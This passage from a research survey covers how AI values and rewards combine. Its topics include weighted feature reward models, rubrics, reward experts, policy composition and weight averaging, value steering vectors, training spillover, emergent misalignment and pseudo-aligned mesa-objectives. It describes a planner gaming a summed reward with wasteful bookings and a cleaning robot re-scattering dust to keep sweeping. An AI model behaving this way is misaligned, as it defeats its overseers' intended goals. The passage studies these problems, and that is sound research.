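A single overall rating accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over the ordinary model. The other 13 features add 3.5 percentage points, about one standard error. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking a language model that already has a concept of helpfulness, rather than from dividing helpfulness into parts.

Including a feature as broad as helpfulness also makes it hard to tell whether people's values are additive. Suppose people value detail only in correct answers. A rater that takes this into account could give a detailed but wrong answer a low helpfulness score. That score would then already reflect the interaction between accuracy and detail, so a weighted sum of the features could predict people's choices well even though their values weren't additive in accuracy and detail. A stricter test would leave out any feature that measures the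 answer's overall quality.

### Reading the weights

The weights changed considerably when a different language model rated the features, even though the human choices came from the same dataset, so the weights can't be read simply as a list of what people care about.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5's ratings | Weight with Flan-T5's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
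| Factual correctness | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Detail and factual correctness matter about equally in both versions, but readability counts against an answer when Flan-T5 does the rating and in its favour in the other version. This reversal presumably comes from the change of rater, not from a change in what people prefer.

One reason is that the two models may score "readable" by different standards. Another is that the features overlap. If two features always had the same score, weights of 0.4 and 0 would give the same predictions as weights of 0.2 and 0.2. Go and colleagues found that most of their features rise and fall together, so many ways of dividing the weight among them would fit the choices about equally well. The weighted total can therefore predict well even when the individual weights mean little.

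### Rubrics for particular questions

The 13 features are the same for every prompt, although a good poem and good medical advice have little in common. A *rubric-based reward* instead uses a checklist written for a particular question or kind of question. A language model checks an answer against each item, and the reward is often the sum of the points.

For example, a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for explaining possible causes, asking about other symptoms and using plain language. An answer that meets the last three criteria but never mentions an ambulance gets 6 points, while one that only advises calling an ambulance gets 5. The person who wrote the rubric probably didn't intend the first answer to score higher.

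Rubric writers could give 7 points for advising an ambulance, or award the other points only if the answer includes that advice. The first option keeps the rule additive, and the second adds an interaction. The second is safer if someone later adds more items to the rubric, because minor merits still couldn't make up for the missing advice. Whoever writes the rubric chooses both the parts and the rule, so we can't learn how people's values combine from either version without comparing it with people's judgements of whole answers.

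### Parts discovered from data

Researchers can also let software choose the parts. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 preferred answers from each of the two datasets that Go and colleagues used. GPT-4o compared each answer with five others and suggested features that set it apart. The researchers removed near-duplicates and rare features, then built a set by repeatedly adding the feature that most helped a smaller language model predict the text of the answers. GPT-4 then rated answers on the chosen features, and the researchers fitted weights to human preferences as before.

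| Features | Accuracy on conversations | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by people | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy here is the percentage of human choices that the model predicts correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The models predicted choices about as well with 50 discovered features as with the list people had written. This makes the method useful when nobody knows what to put on the list. But we can't tell from accuracy which list describes what people value, since two quite different lists did about equally well.

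More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better answers. On the Reddit data, increasing the number of discovered features from 14 to 50 raised prediction accuracy by about 2 points, but the win rate of the chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 68.5% to 55%. A model can get better at predicting choices between typical pairs of answers while getting worse at picking the best answer from a large set.

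Another way to find parts starts from a language model's internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which these lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Luo and colleagues (2025) treat such directions as components of preference. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lists their method among several that learn components from people's choices alone and can then reweight them for new preferences.

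These directions need not match anything a person would name. Suppose someone's values are 3a + b, where a is how detailed an answer is and b is how friendly it is. We could instead describe each answer by p = a + b and q = a − b. The person's values are then 2p + q, which gives every answer the same score as 3a + b, so their choices can't show whether they care about detail and friendliness or about p and q. Principal component analysis selects the directions that capture more of the variation among answers, which doesn't tell us what the person wants.

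### Experts for different kinds of prompt

A fixed set of weights can't represent someone who wants rigour in a physics answer and imagination in a story. Wang and colleagues studied reward models that contain several smaller scoring functions, called *experts*, and a *router* that gives each expert a weight depending on the prompt:

reward = π₁(prompt) × r₁(prompt, answer) + π₂(prompt) × r₂(prompt, answer) + …

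The weights π are positive and sum to 1. In an ordinary model of this kind, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight, and the experts behaved similarly. The researchers therefore added three terms to the training objective. The first rewards relying on few experts for each prompt, the second rewards using all the experts about equally across prompts, and the third rewards uncorrelated judgements among the experts. The researchers called the result a *sparse* mixture and tested it in three ways.

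**Coherence** means that the prompts sent to an expert have something in common. The researchers trained five experts on Reddit questions without giving the model their categories (academic, professional, cooking or fiction). In the sparse mixture, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated each expert belonged to that expert's main category, compared with 60.8% in the ordinary mixture.

**Correspondence** means that an expert judges answers to its own kind of prompt better than the other experts do. In the sparse mixture, experts beat the average expert by 5.56 percentage points in their own category, while in the ordinary mixture they did slightly worse than average.

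The researchers also tested correspondence by changing the router's weights directly. They used a dataset in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion, such as clarity or creativity, removed the criterion from the prompt, and gave more weight to the expert associated with it. When that expert received all the weight, more than 60% of the previously wrong choices became right. Raising the weight of randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, but raising the associated expert's weight worked better.

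Composability means that the experts can be recombined to represent new preferences. The researchers trained 20 experts on a large collection of general preferences, froze them, and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of each new criterion. Average accuracy over seven criteria rose by 25.81 points to 72.10% for the sparse mixture, and by 9.57 points to 53.47% for the ordinary one. Both mixtures had the same architecture, training data and method of adjustment, so the difference must come from the extra terms in training.

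This specialisation came with lower overall accuracy. On the Reddit questions, the sparse mixture scored 70.2% and the ordinary one 72.9%. On the larger collection, the gap was about one point. Wang and colleagues attribute the Reddit gap mainly to the router, which often didn't give the most weight to the expert that judged a category best.

The large gain from 50 examples is less impressive than it looks, because many of the new criteria were nearly the opposite of ordinary preferences. A reward model with a single scoring function was right only 19–39% of the time on five of the seven criteria, including humour and creativity. Each choice had only two options, so reversing the model's answers on those five criteria and keeping them on the other two would raise its average accuracy to 72.6%, slightly higher than the sparse mixture's. Fifty examples would usually be enough to tell which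 criteria to reverse.

The sparse mixture did do better than this with a larger underlying model, reaching 80.2%, compared with the 75.3% that reversing the single model's answers where necessary would give. Another test used five simulated users, each represented by a different weighting of ten reward models. Adjusting the router improved the sparse mixture's accuracy by 2.47 points and made the ordinary mixture slightly worse. Reversal wouldn't help in that test, because the single model was already right 92% of the time. These results suggest that specialised experts are easier to recombine, though the advantage is smaller than the headline gain implies.

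The experts also aren't components of value in the usual sense. The router takes only the prompt as input, so an expert's description, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", indicates when the model uses it but not what it rewards in an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they adapted the model to prefer innovative answers, the expert whose weight rose most specialised in questions with a factual error or an absurd premise. That expert may well reward originality, but we can't tell from its description.

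### Learning what a value means before weighing it

Another approach is to learn the parts from people who know what they mean. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values and divide the problem in two:

1. Learn what each value means in practice from comparisons that concern only that value, such as how much more sustainable one car journey is than another.
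2. Learn how much weight each agent gives to each value by observing what the agent does.

In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly slower motorway.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, which is the less efficient route but uses less fuel. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability. A system that has already learned what both values mean can consider how much efficiency the driver gave up and how much fuel they saved.

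This works only if the first step measures *how much* better one journey is, not just which is better. Suppose the system correctly learned which route was more efficient but made the efficiency scale twice as large. The efficiency scores would become −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, so the system would predict the wrong route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use comparisons that include a number for how large the difference is, and suggest that people could supply these by rating each journey on a scale.

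The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, that values add up over the steps of a journey, and that each agent's overall preference is a weighted sum of values with no negative weights. The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters, who balance professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Since the simulated agents followed weighted sums, these tests can show whether the method recovers preferences of this kind, but not whether people have them.

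Fitting the two steps separately, rather than everything at once, lets researchers check whether a wrong prediction of someone's choice came from an error about how sustainable the options are or about how much the person cares about sustainability. But it requires people to judge how sustainable something is without letting their other values influence the answer, and this kind of judgment may be harder for values such as fairness than for fuel consumption.

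### Do models pick out the parts people meant?

Most preference data don't include a separate set of comparisons for each value. Suppose someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant could conclude that the person wants clear explanations or that they want family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this ambiguity.

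Each item pairs a value with a less important preference, such as one about style. The values include six duties from W. D. Ross's list and five social values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model sees examples in which the value and the preference always go together, then gets a test question that separates them.

| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal language (the user always chooses this) | Promotes justice, informal language |
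| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

The model has to predict whether the user would choose the first option in the test question, which fits the value, or the second, which fits the style. The researchers tested nine models with 5 to 40 examples per question. On average, the models predicted the option that fits the value only 30% of the time, and every model did so less often than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

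The 30% may not be a mistake. Let a be how much more the user values avoiding harm than promoting justice, and let b be how much more they value formal language than informal. If the two preferences are additive, every example shows that a + b is greater than 0. The answer to the test question depends on whether a − b is greater than 0, which the examples don't settle. This also explains why 40 examples helped no more than five, since each extra one only confirmed that a + b was positive.

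The result does show that when the evidence is ambiguous, the models tend to assume that b is larger than a, meaning that the user cares more about formality than about harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable, since people do sometimes choose for superficial reasons. But even when the instructions told the models to follow the value, which removes most of the ambiguity, they did so only 33% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the style.

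The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented. Their difficulty therefore seems to be inferring which value explains a series of choices, rather than applying a value they have been given. This supports giving models named parts, as Go and colleagues and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, rather than relying on the models to find the right ones.

People could usually match the options to the intended values, so the descriptions were clear enough. But nobody gave people the main test, so we don't know how often they would follow the value when it conflicts with the style. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and current models may do better. The models also learned from examples in a prompt. Training a reward model on thousands of such choices might produce different assumptions, although the choices would be just as ambiguous if the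 value and the style always occurred together.

### When a weighted sum fits the data but not the person

Weighted sums have predicted about two thirds of the choices in these datasets. This is weak evidence about how any one person's values combine, because the datasets pool many people's choices and lack an estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given the noise in those choices.

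Even a perfect fit can mislead if the data lack some combinations of features. Suppose people value detail in a correct answer but think it makes a wrong answer worse, because it makes the mistake more convincing. Suppose also that every wrong answer in the data is brief.

| Answer | Actual value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and brief | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and detailed | 3 | 3 |
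| Wrong and detailed (not in the data) | −1 | 2 |

A rule that gives 1 point for correctness and 2 for detail fits the first three rows exactly. More data of the same kind would only increase our confidence in the rule. But it ranks a detailed wrong answer above a brief correct one, although people would consider the detailed wrong answer the worst of the four. If developers train a language model to score highly under this rule, and correct answers are hard to find, the model can learn to write detailed wrong ones.

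A good fit is therefore evidence about people's values mainly for the combinations of features in the data. The job experiment keeps whole combinations out of training. Neither Go and colleagues nor Bravansky and colleagues did this, so their tests would not have revealed an interaction like this one. Even a few judgements of detailed wrong answers would reveal the interaction.

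## When objectives are combined, do trained systems combine with them?

Developers who have built a reward model from parts, such as scores for accuracy and friendliness, still have to train a system to act on it. They usually can't do this by training one system on each part and then combining the systems in the same way as the scores, even when the scores are simply added.

### Why adding rewards doesn't add behaviours

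Suppose a robot can go to one of three rooms, and we could train it on either of two rewards.

| Room | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A robot trained on the first reward always goes left, and one trained on the second always goes right. Tossing a coin to decide which robot to follow earns a total of 1. Going to the middle earns 1.4, but neither robot ever goes there.

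The value of a fixed behaviour adds up across rewards, so always going to the middle earns 0.7 on each reward and 1.4 on their sum. The best behaviours don't combine this way, because each specialist keeps only the behaviour that is best for its own reward. Going to the middle is best for the sum but second best for each reward, so neither specialist keeps it.

We could instead combine what the specialists have learned about all their options. Many learning agents estimate the total reward they would get by taking each action and then acting as well as possible. Adding the two specialists' estimates for the three rooms gives 1, 1 and 1.4, which is correct.

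Adding estimates can fail when reaching a room takes several steps. Suppose a west corridor leads to the left and right rooms, and an east corridor leads only to the middle room. Both specialists rate the west corridor at 1, the first because it leads to the left room and the second because it leads to the right. The sum is 2, compared with 1.4 for the east corridor. A robot that follows the sum goes west, has to choose one of the two rooms, and earns 1.

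Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, tested simulated robots on almost the same problem, with 0.75 in place of 0.7. They compared adding the estimates with a more cautious method, *generalised policy improvement*, which rates each action by the reward the robot would get if it took that action and then followed one of its old specialists. If the middle room is several steps away, both specialists would turn back after the first step, so the method never rates a step towards the middle as worthwhile.

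In a small grid world, the cautious method did well when the two goals were incompatible, such as going left and going right, while adding the estimates left the robot unable to settle on either. When the goals were compatible, such as going left and going up, adding worked well and the cautious method often failed to do both. Both methods did poorly when the best place was a compromise that neither specialist visited, though the cautious method did find the compromise in one harder test with a simulated ant.

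Hunt and colleagues proved that one can correct the weighted sum of the two estimates by subtracting a term that measures how much the specialists' later choices would diverge. In the corridor example, the correction would be 1 for the west corridor and 0 for the east. This correction is an interaction between the two objectives, even though their rewards don't interact. The robot has to learn the correction from experience, which becomes much harder with more than two specialists.

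### Special cases in which solutions combine

The cautious method is most useful when an agent can quickly work out what its old behaviours would earn under a new reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this when the environment stays the same and every reward is a weighted sum of the same features. For each old behaviour, the agent stores *successor features*, which are discounted feature totals like those Abbeel and Ng used. It then multiplies them by the new weights to get the behaviour's value under the new reward.

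The agent is then guaranteed to do at least as well as the best of its old behaviours, if its estimates are exact. Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible behaviour:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × φ_max × d.

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on. If the robot earns a room's reward at every step it spends there, and γ is 0.9, staying in the middle earns a discounted total of 1.4 / 0.1 = 14. The specialists trained on the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum has weights (1, 1), so d is 1 and the loss is at most 20. No policy can earn more than 14, so this limit guarantees nothing. If the robot had also trained on the weights (1, 0.9), the limit would fall to 2.

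The method can still work well in practice. In one test, an agent collected objects of three types whose rewards changed at random over 250 tasks, and it received more than twice as much reward as another agent that also reused old behaviours. In another test, a simulated arm trained on four targets also improved at reaching eight others. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to some rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

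Under stricter conditions, old solutions combine into one that is exactly optimal. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considered problems that share the same environment and the same running costs, and differ only in the cost of where the system ends up. The controller also pays for pushing the system away from how it would move by itself. If the final costs f₁, f₂ and so on combine as

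f = −log(w₁e^(−f₁) + w₂e^(−f₂) + …),

then the best controller for f is a mixture of the old controllers. Each controller's share is proportional to its w multiplied by e^(−v), where v is the cost it expects from the current position. For example, suppose an arm could reach for either of two targets, with equal weights and expected costs of 1 and 3. The first controller gets 88% of the mixture. If something knocks the arm so that the costs are reversed, so are the shares. Todorov's simulated arm could switch targets in this way.

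But combining objectives with Todorov's formula is different from adding them. Suppose the first specialist's penalties for ending in the left room, the middle and the right room are 0, 3 and 10, and the second's are 10, 3 and 0. The sums are 10, 6 and 10, so the middle is best. With weights of one half, Todorov's formula gives 0.7, 3 and 0.7, so the middle is worst. The formula describes the task of reaching either target, whereas the sum favors a compromise between them.

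Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, combined tasks using "and", "or" and "not". Their guarantee requires that:

- all the tasks take place in the same environment;
- actions always have the same results;
- the rewards differ only at the goals;
- the agent has learned the value of heading for every goal, including those its current task doesn't reward.

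The last condition keeps information that specialists usually discard. Suppose each of four rooms contains a goal, and the agent starts at the bottom right. Its nearest top room is the top right, and its nearest left room is the bottom left. Ordinary estimates for "reach a top room" and "reach a left room" would cover only these nearest goals, so the agent couldn't combine them to find the top left room. With an estimate for every goal, it can compare the two tasks' values for each goal. Taking the smaller value represents "and", and taking the larger represents "or". From these two tasks, plus one where every goal is wanted and one where none is, the agent can solve all 16 tasks that divide the four goals into wanted and unwanted.

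In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved that when each goal is either wanted or unwanted, the agent needs to learn only two tasks, one where every goal is wanted and one where none is. The value of heading for a goal is the reward collected on the way plus one of two final rewards, so the agent can assemble the solution to any other task from parts of those two solutions. In their experiments, training on more tasks didn't improve performance.

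The shortcut depends on each action having a predictable result. Suppose a fast lift takes the robot to goal A or goal B at random, while slow stairs lead reliably to each. A robot whose goal is only A or only B should take the stairs, but one that can go to either should take the lift. Neither single-goal solution includes taking the lift. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give an example in which every set of goals can require a different best behaviour, so ten goals could require about a thousand behaviours. Simple objectives can therefore combine by a simple rule even when their solutions do not. This is a worst case, though, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that their combined solutions stayed optimal or nearly optimal in several tests that broke the method's assumptions.

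Training a language model with human feedback meets some of these conditions. Adding a word to a text always has the same result, and the reward usually depends on the finished answer. But each possible answer would then be a separate goal, and no model could learn a value for each one. Researchers who want to combine language models have therefore tried a cruder approach.

### Averaging trained models

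A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained several copies of the same model on different rewards and then averaged their parameters:

1. Start every copy from the same pre-trained model.
2. Train each copy on its own reward.
3. Take a weighted average of the copies' parameters, and adjust the weights until the result suits a particular user.

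Averaging requires only one training run per reward. The alternative, training a new model on each weighted sum of the rewards, requires a separate run for every trade-off a user might want.

Averaging the specialists' parameters can find a compromise that neither specialist reached, even though tossing a coin between them did badly. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the two rewards are −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². Training on the first reward gives θ = 1, and training on the second gives θ = −1. Each specialist scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other, for a total of −4. The average, θ = 0, scores −1 on both, for a total of −2, and no θ has a higher total.

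The example works because each reward falls away smoothly around its peak. Rame and colleagues proved that averaging approximately works for rewards shaped like this, under a further condition on how they curve. They argue that the proof is relevant when the copies stay close together. Pre-training helps by giving the copies a good shared starting point and keeping them from drifting far apart. Averaging doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, partly because two networks can use different neurons for the same job, so averaging blends unrelated parts. Matching up the neurons first has had only moderate success.

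Rame and colleagues tested the method on the language model LLaMA-7B. For news summaries, one reward model rewarded completeness and another factual accuracy. The averaged models did better on both rewards than a straight line between the two specialists would predict, and came close to the models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. On a measure of the distance from an ideal trade-off, where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training on weighted sums scored 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging four copies, each trained on a different reward, also worked for a conversational assistant.

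In the assistant test, however, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Specialists in such similar objectives should be easy to combine. The case for averaging also assumes that the user wants a weighted sum of the rewards. If someone values detail only in correct answers, some average of a detail specialist and an accuracy specialist might still suit them, but the theory doesn't show that it would. Wang and colleagues' sparse reward experts avoid the problem of combining behaviours, because their scores are combined before a system trains on them.

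### Directions for values

Another way to combine objectives is to change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A *value vector* is a direction in these activations that tracks how far the model acts on a given value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, extracted vectors for ten values from Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence and power:

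1. Collect a model's answers to questions that people really asked chatbots.
2. Have another language model sort the answers into those that express the value and those that don't.
3. Average the activations over each answer, and then over each group of answers.
4. Subtract the second group's average from the first's.

To strengthen the value, the researchers multiplied the vector by a number and added the result to the activations at every word or part of a word. Stronger steering did more damage, so they chose a number small enough that the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than five points.

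Han and colleagues extracted each vector twice, once when the model expressed the value unprompted and once when an instruction told it to. The two versions only partly overlapped. The part unique to the unprompted version made the model's vocabulary more varied. The part unique to the prompted version made the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation tasks and in attempts to get around its safety training. A vector for "benevolence" extracted from prompted responses can therefore also contain a tendency to obey.

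The vectors also reproduced much of the pattern in Schwartz's theory, in which some values go together and others conflict. This is good evidence that they capture something about values, but it makes the values harder to adjust separately. Suppose two vectors have length 1 and a *cosine similarity* of 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Moving the model four units along the first also moves it two units along the second. Adding four units of each moves it six units along each.

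Subtracting the overlap between two value vectors stops the first from moving the model along the second, but it may also remove part of what the first value means. For example, removing everything that benevolence shares with concern for strangers may leave an unusual kind of benevolence.

Even when two vectors are at right angles, their effects might not add up, because later layers of the model transform the activations non-linearly. A direct test would add two value vectors separately and then together, and check whether each value rises as much in combination as it does alone. Researchers would also need to check that the combination hadn't just damaged the model's answers, since adding two vectors at full strength disturbs the activations more than adding one.

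### When training on one value changes others

Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. In *may research note* (2026), Liu measured this with nine constraints taken from published rules for AI systems. Three concerned the user's relationship with the model (such as not affirming delusions), three concerned honesty (such as not telling white lies), and three concerned discrimination (such as not using stereotypes).

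For each constraint, the experiment used situations in which following it conflicted with another value, such as the user's autonomy. A copy of Olmo-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on pairs of responses in which the better one followed the constraint. Liu then tested each of the nine copies on all nine constraints. The effect on constraint j of training on constraint i was

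M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j)),

where a(∅, j) is how often the original model put constraint j first, and a(i, j) is how often the trained copy did. Suppose the original model avoids white lies 60% of the time, and training it not to use stereotypes raises this to 70%. The *spillover* is then (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25, meaning that the training removed a quarter of the remaining failures. A fall to 50% would give −0.25.

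Nine constraints have 72 such spillovers. Liu tested how well several methods could predict their order, from the most positive to the most negative.

| Method of predicting the spillovers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Train the same model on other samples of the data | 0.8 |
| Train a different model on the same constraints | About 0.63 |
| Compare the constraints' value vectors | 0.32 |

The first row shows that the differences between spillovers repeat too closely to be just noise. The second row is a more realistic ceiling for a method that has to predict spillovers without training the target model. Value vectors reached about half of that ceiling and predicted spillovers better than comparing written descriptions of the constraints did.

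The evidence for the vectors is still weak. Even if the 72 spillovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. They aren't independent, because each constraint appears in 16 of them. Similarity is also symmetric, so it predicts that stereotype training affects white lies as much as white-lie training affects stereotypes, though the actual effects could differ a lot.

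Some of the agreement between models may also come from the data rather than from the values. Every training set taught a copy to put a constraint ahead of something else, so each copy may have learned to favour constraints in general. A copy trained on stereotypes would then tell fewer white lies even if the two values had nothing else in common.

Spillover counts against the idea that each named value is a separate component that developers can adjust by itself. By itself it isn't fatal to adjusting values, though. Suppose training on honesty raises kindness by 0.4 for every 1 it raises honesty, and training on kindness does the same for honesty. Developers who want to raise honesty by 1 and leave kindness alone could train towards honesty by 1.19 and against kindness by 0.48:

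- honesty changes by 1.19 − 0.4 × 0.48 = 1.00;
- kindness changes by 0.4 × 1.19 − 0.48 = 0.00.

This works only if the developers know the spillovers and the effects of different kinds of training add up. Knowing the spillovers is demanding. According to Liu, earlier work divided Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, two documents on how the companies' models should behave, into about 200 testable statements. With 200 values, there are 39,800 spillovers from one value to another. Liu's experiment didn't test whether the effects add up, because it trained each copy on one constraint at a time. If training on honesty and kindness together has effects that differ from the sum of their separate effects, developers would also need to measure interactions, and 200 values form 19,900 pairs.

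### Emergent misalignment

A much more worrying spillover is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. If a model's conduct in medicine were a separate component from its conduct in other fields, training on medical examples would change only its conduct in medicine.

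One possible explanation is that the bad behaviours share a direction in the model's activations. Examples of bad medical advice fit both a narrow rule, "give bad medical advice", and a broader one, "give bad advice". If the model already has a direction for harmful or careless behaviour in general, shifting along it would fit all the examples. To be harmful only about medicine, the model would also have to learn to tie the harm to the topic. As in goal misgeneralisation, the training data fit more than one rule, and the system doesn't learn the narrow one.

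*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives this explanation some support, finding that internal features linked to particular personas can control the effect. But the difference between a model's activations before and after training is not necessarily a direction for harm. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after narrow training, using the first few words of random web pages. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added this difference to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling one's risk and buying high-growth stocks.

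That difference therefore reflects both the topic of the training and any general tendency to cause harm. To separate them, researchers could look for what models trained on different topics have in common. If removing the shared part from a model trained on bad medical advice stopped it from behaving badly elsewhere but left its medical advice just as bad, that would be strong evidence that a shared direction causes the broader effect.

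*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also raises doubts about how far such experiments apply to ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to examples that share one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. This warning also applies to Liu's nine copies, since each was trained on examples of a single constraint.

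If a shared direction explains emergent misalignment, the model's values may still be compositional, but with different components from the ones people named. "Bad medical advice" would consist of a general tendency to give bad advice and the topic of medicine, and training would have changed the tendency. A small number of shared directions would also make spillovers easier to predict. If ten directions accounted for 200 values, developers could describe each value by ten numbers, or 2,000 in total, instead of measuring 39,800 spillovers. But they would have to adjust the shared directions, so changing one named value would also affect others that depend on the same directions.

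### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Combining also matters when an AI system divides a task that is too complicated for people to judge. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose training such a system as follows:

1. A powerful planner divides a hard task into subtasks.
2. An AI system of roughly human ability, which developers have aligned with human judgements, solves each subtask and scores the solution.
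3. The planner combines the partial solutions.
4. A program checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. The planner's reward is the score for correctness plus the sum of the scores for the subtasks.

When people's values change, developers can update the human-level system and use it to train the planner further. But nobody judges whether the complete solution is aligned. The proposal relies on what Mai and colleagues call the *part-to-complete generalization* hypothesis, that a planner trained on aligned solutions to subtasks will learn to combine them into an aligned whole.

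Their own example shows how this could fail. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, so it divides the job into asking each person what they like, finding a restaurant on everyone's list, and booking a table. A good plan follows that order, but a bad one books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one they all like. If five people each name one restaurant they all share and four that nobody else names, the bad plan makes 25 bookings, including five at the shared restaurant. Each subtask is harmless on its own, but the bad plan wastes the time of many restaurants.

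The reward may not distinguish between the plans. If the final check is only that the group has a table somewhere everyone likes, both plans pass. The bad plan involves more bookings, so it could earn a higher total if each successful booking adds to the score. The plans differ in quality because of the order of their steps, which the sum of the subtask scores leaves out.

Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold:

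- Limit how the planner may combine solutions. In the restaurant example, a ban on loops inside other loops would have ruled out the bad plan.
- Avoid making the subtasks too simple, because this moves more of the difficult reasoning into the step that nobody judges.
- Have the planner summarise the complete solution, and let the human-level system judge the summary.

The third suggestion is less simple than judging only parts, and it depends on the summary including the 25 bookings. Mai and colleagues also argue that the combination would be hard to game, because the planner would have to pass many separate checks at once. But the bad restaurant plan passes all of its checks, and adding more doesn't help if each one covers only a single step.

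They are optimistic because a capable model may infer what the people who approved the partial solutions wanted. They compare this with *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trained by a weaker one learns more of the intended behaviour than the weaker one could teach. Emergent misalignment also suggests that training on parts can have broad effects. If training on bad advice about one topic can make a model worse in general, training on good solutions to many subtasks might make it better in general. But a model with good objectives can still combine the parts badly, for example if it fails to recognize that the bookings inconvenience the restaurants.

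The paper is a proposal without experiments, and Mai and colleagues say researchers need to test the hypothesis on different kinds of task. They suggest tasks that only experts can judge as a whole. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts during training, and experts would then judge the complete solutions. The most informative tasks would be those like the restaurant booking, where the same acceptable parts can make a good or a bad whole. Mai and colleagues add that their method doesn't directly address the planner's internal objectives, which could differ from the reward even if every solution in training were good.

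## Could a trained system's own objective be the training objective with a small change?

A trained system's mesa-objective, the criterion it uses to choose between actions, can differ from the base objective that training used to select the system. If the base objective is a sum of components, the system might learn most of them correctly and get one slightly wrong.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Arguably every system has a behavioural objective, even one that doesn't search for anything. For example, a bottle cap's behavioural objective would be to behave like a bottle cap.

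The base objective scores whole systems, while the mesa-objective scores the actions available to one system. We can compare the two only if we can translate both into scores for outcomes, such as whether a robot ends up at a door.

### Ways to seem aligned

Hubinger and colleagues call a system *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in all the situations it may meet later. They describe several ways this could happen, mostly using imaginary cleaning robots:

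- In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the mesa-objective happens to advance the base objective. A robot that maximises the number of times it has swept a dusty floor will leave floors clean. If it later gets a way to scatter the dust again, it will use it so that it can keep sweeping.
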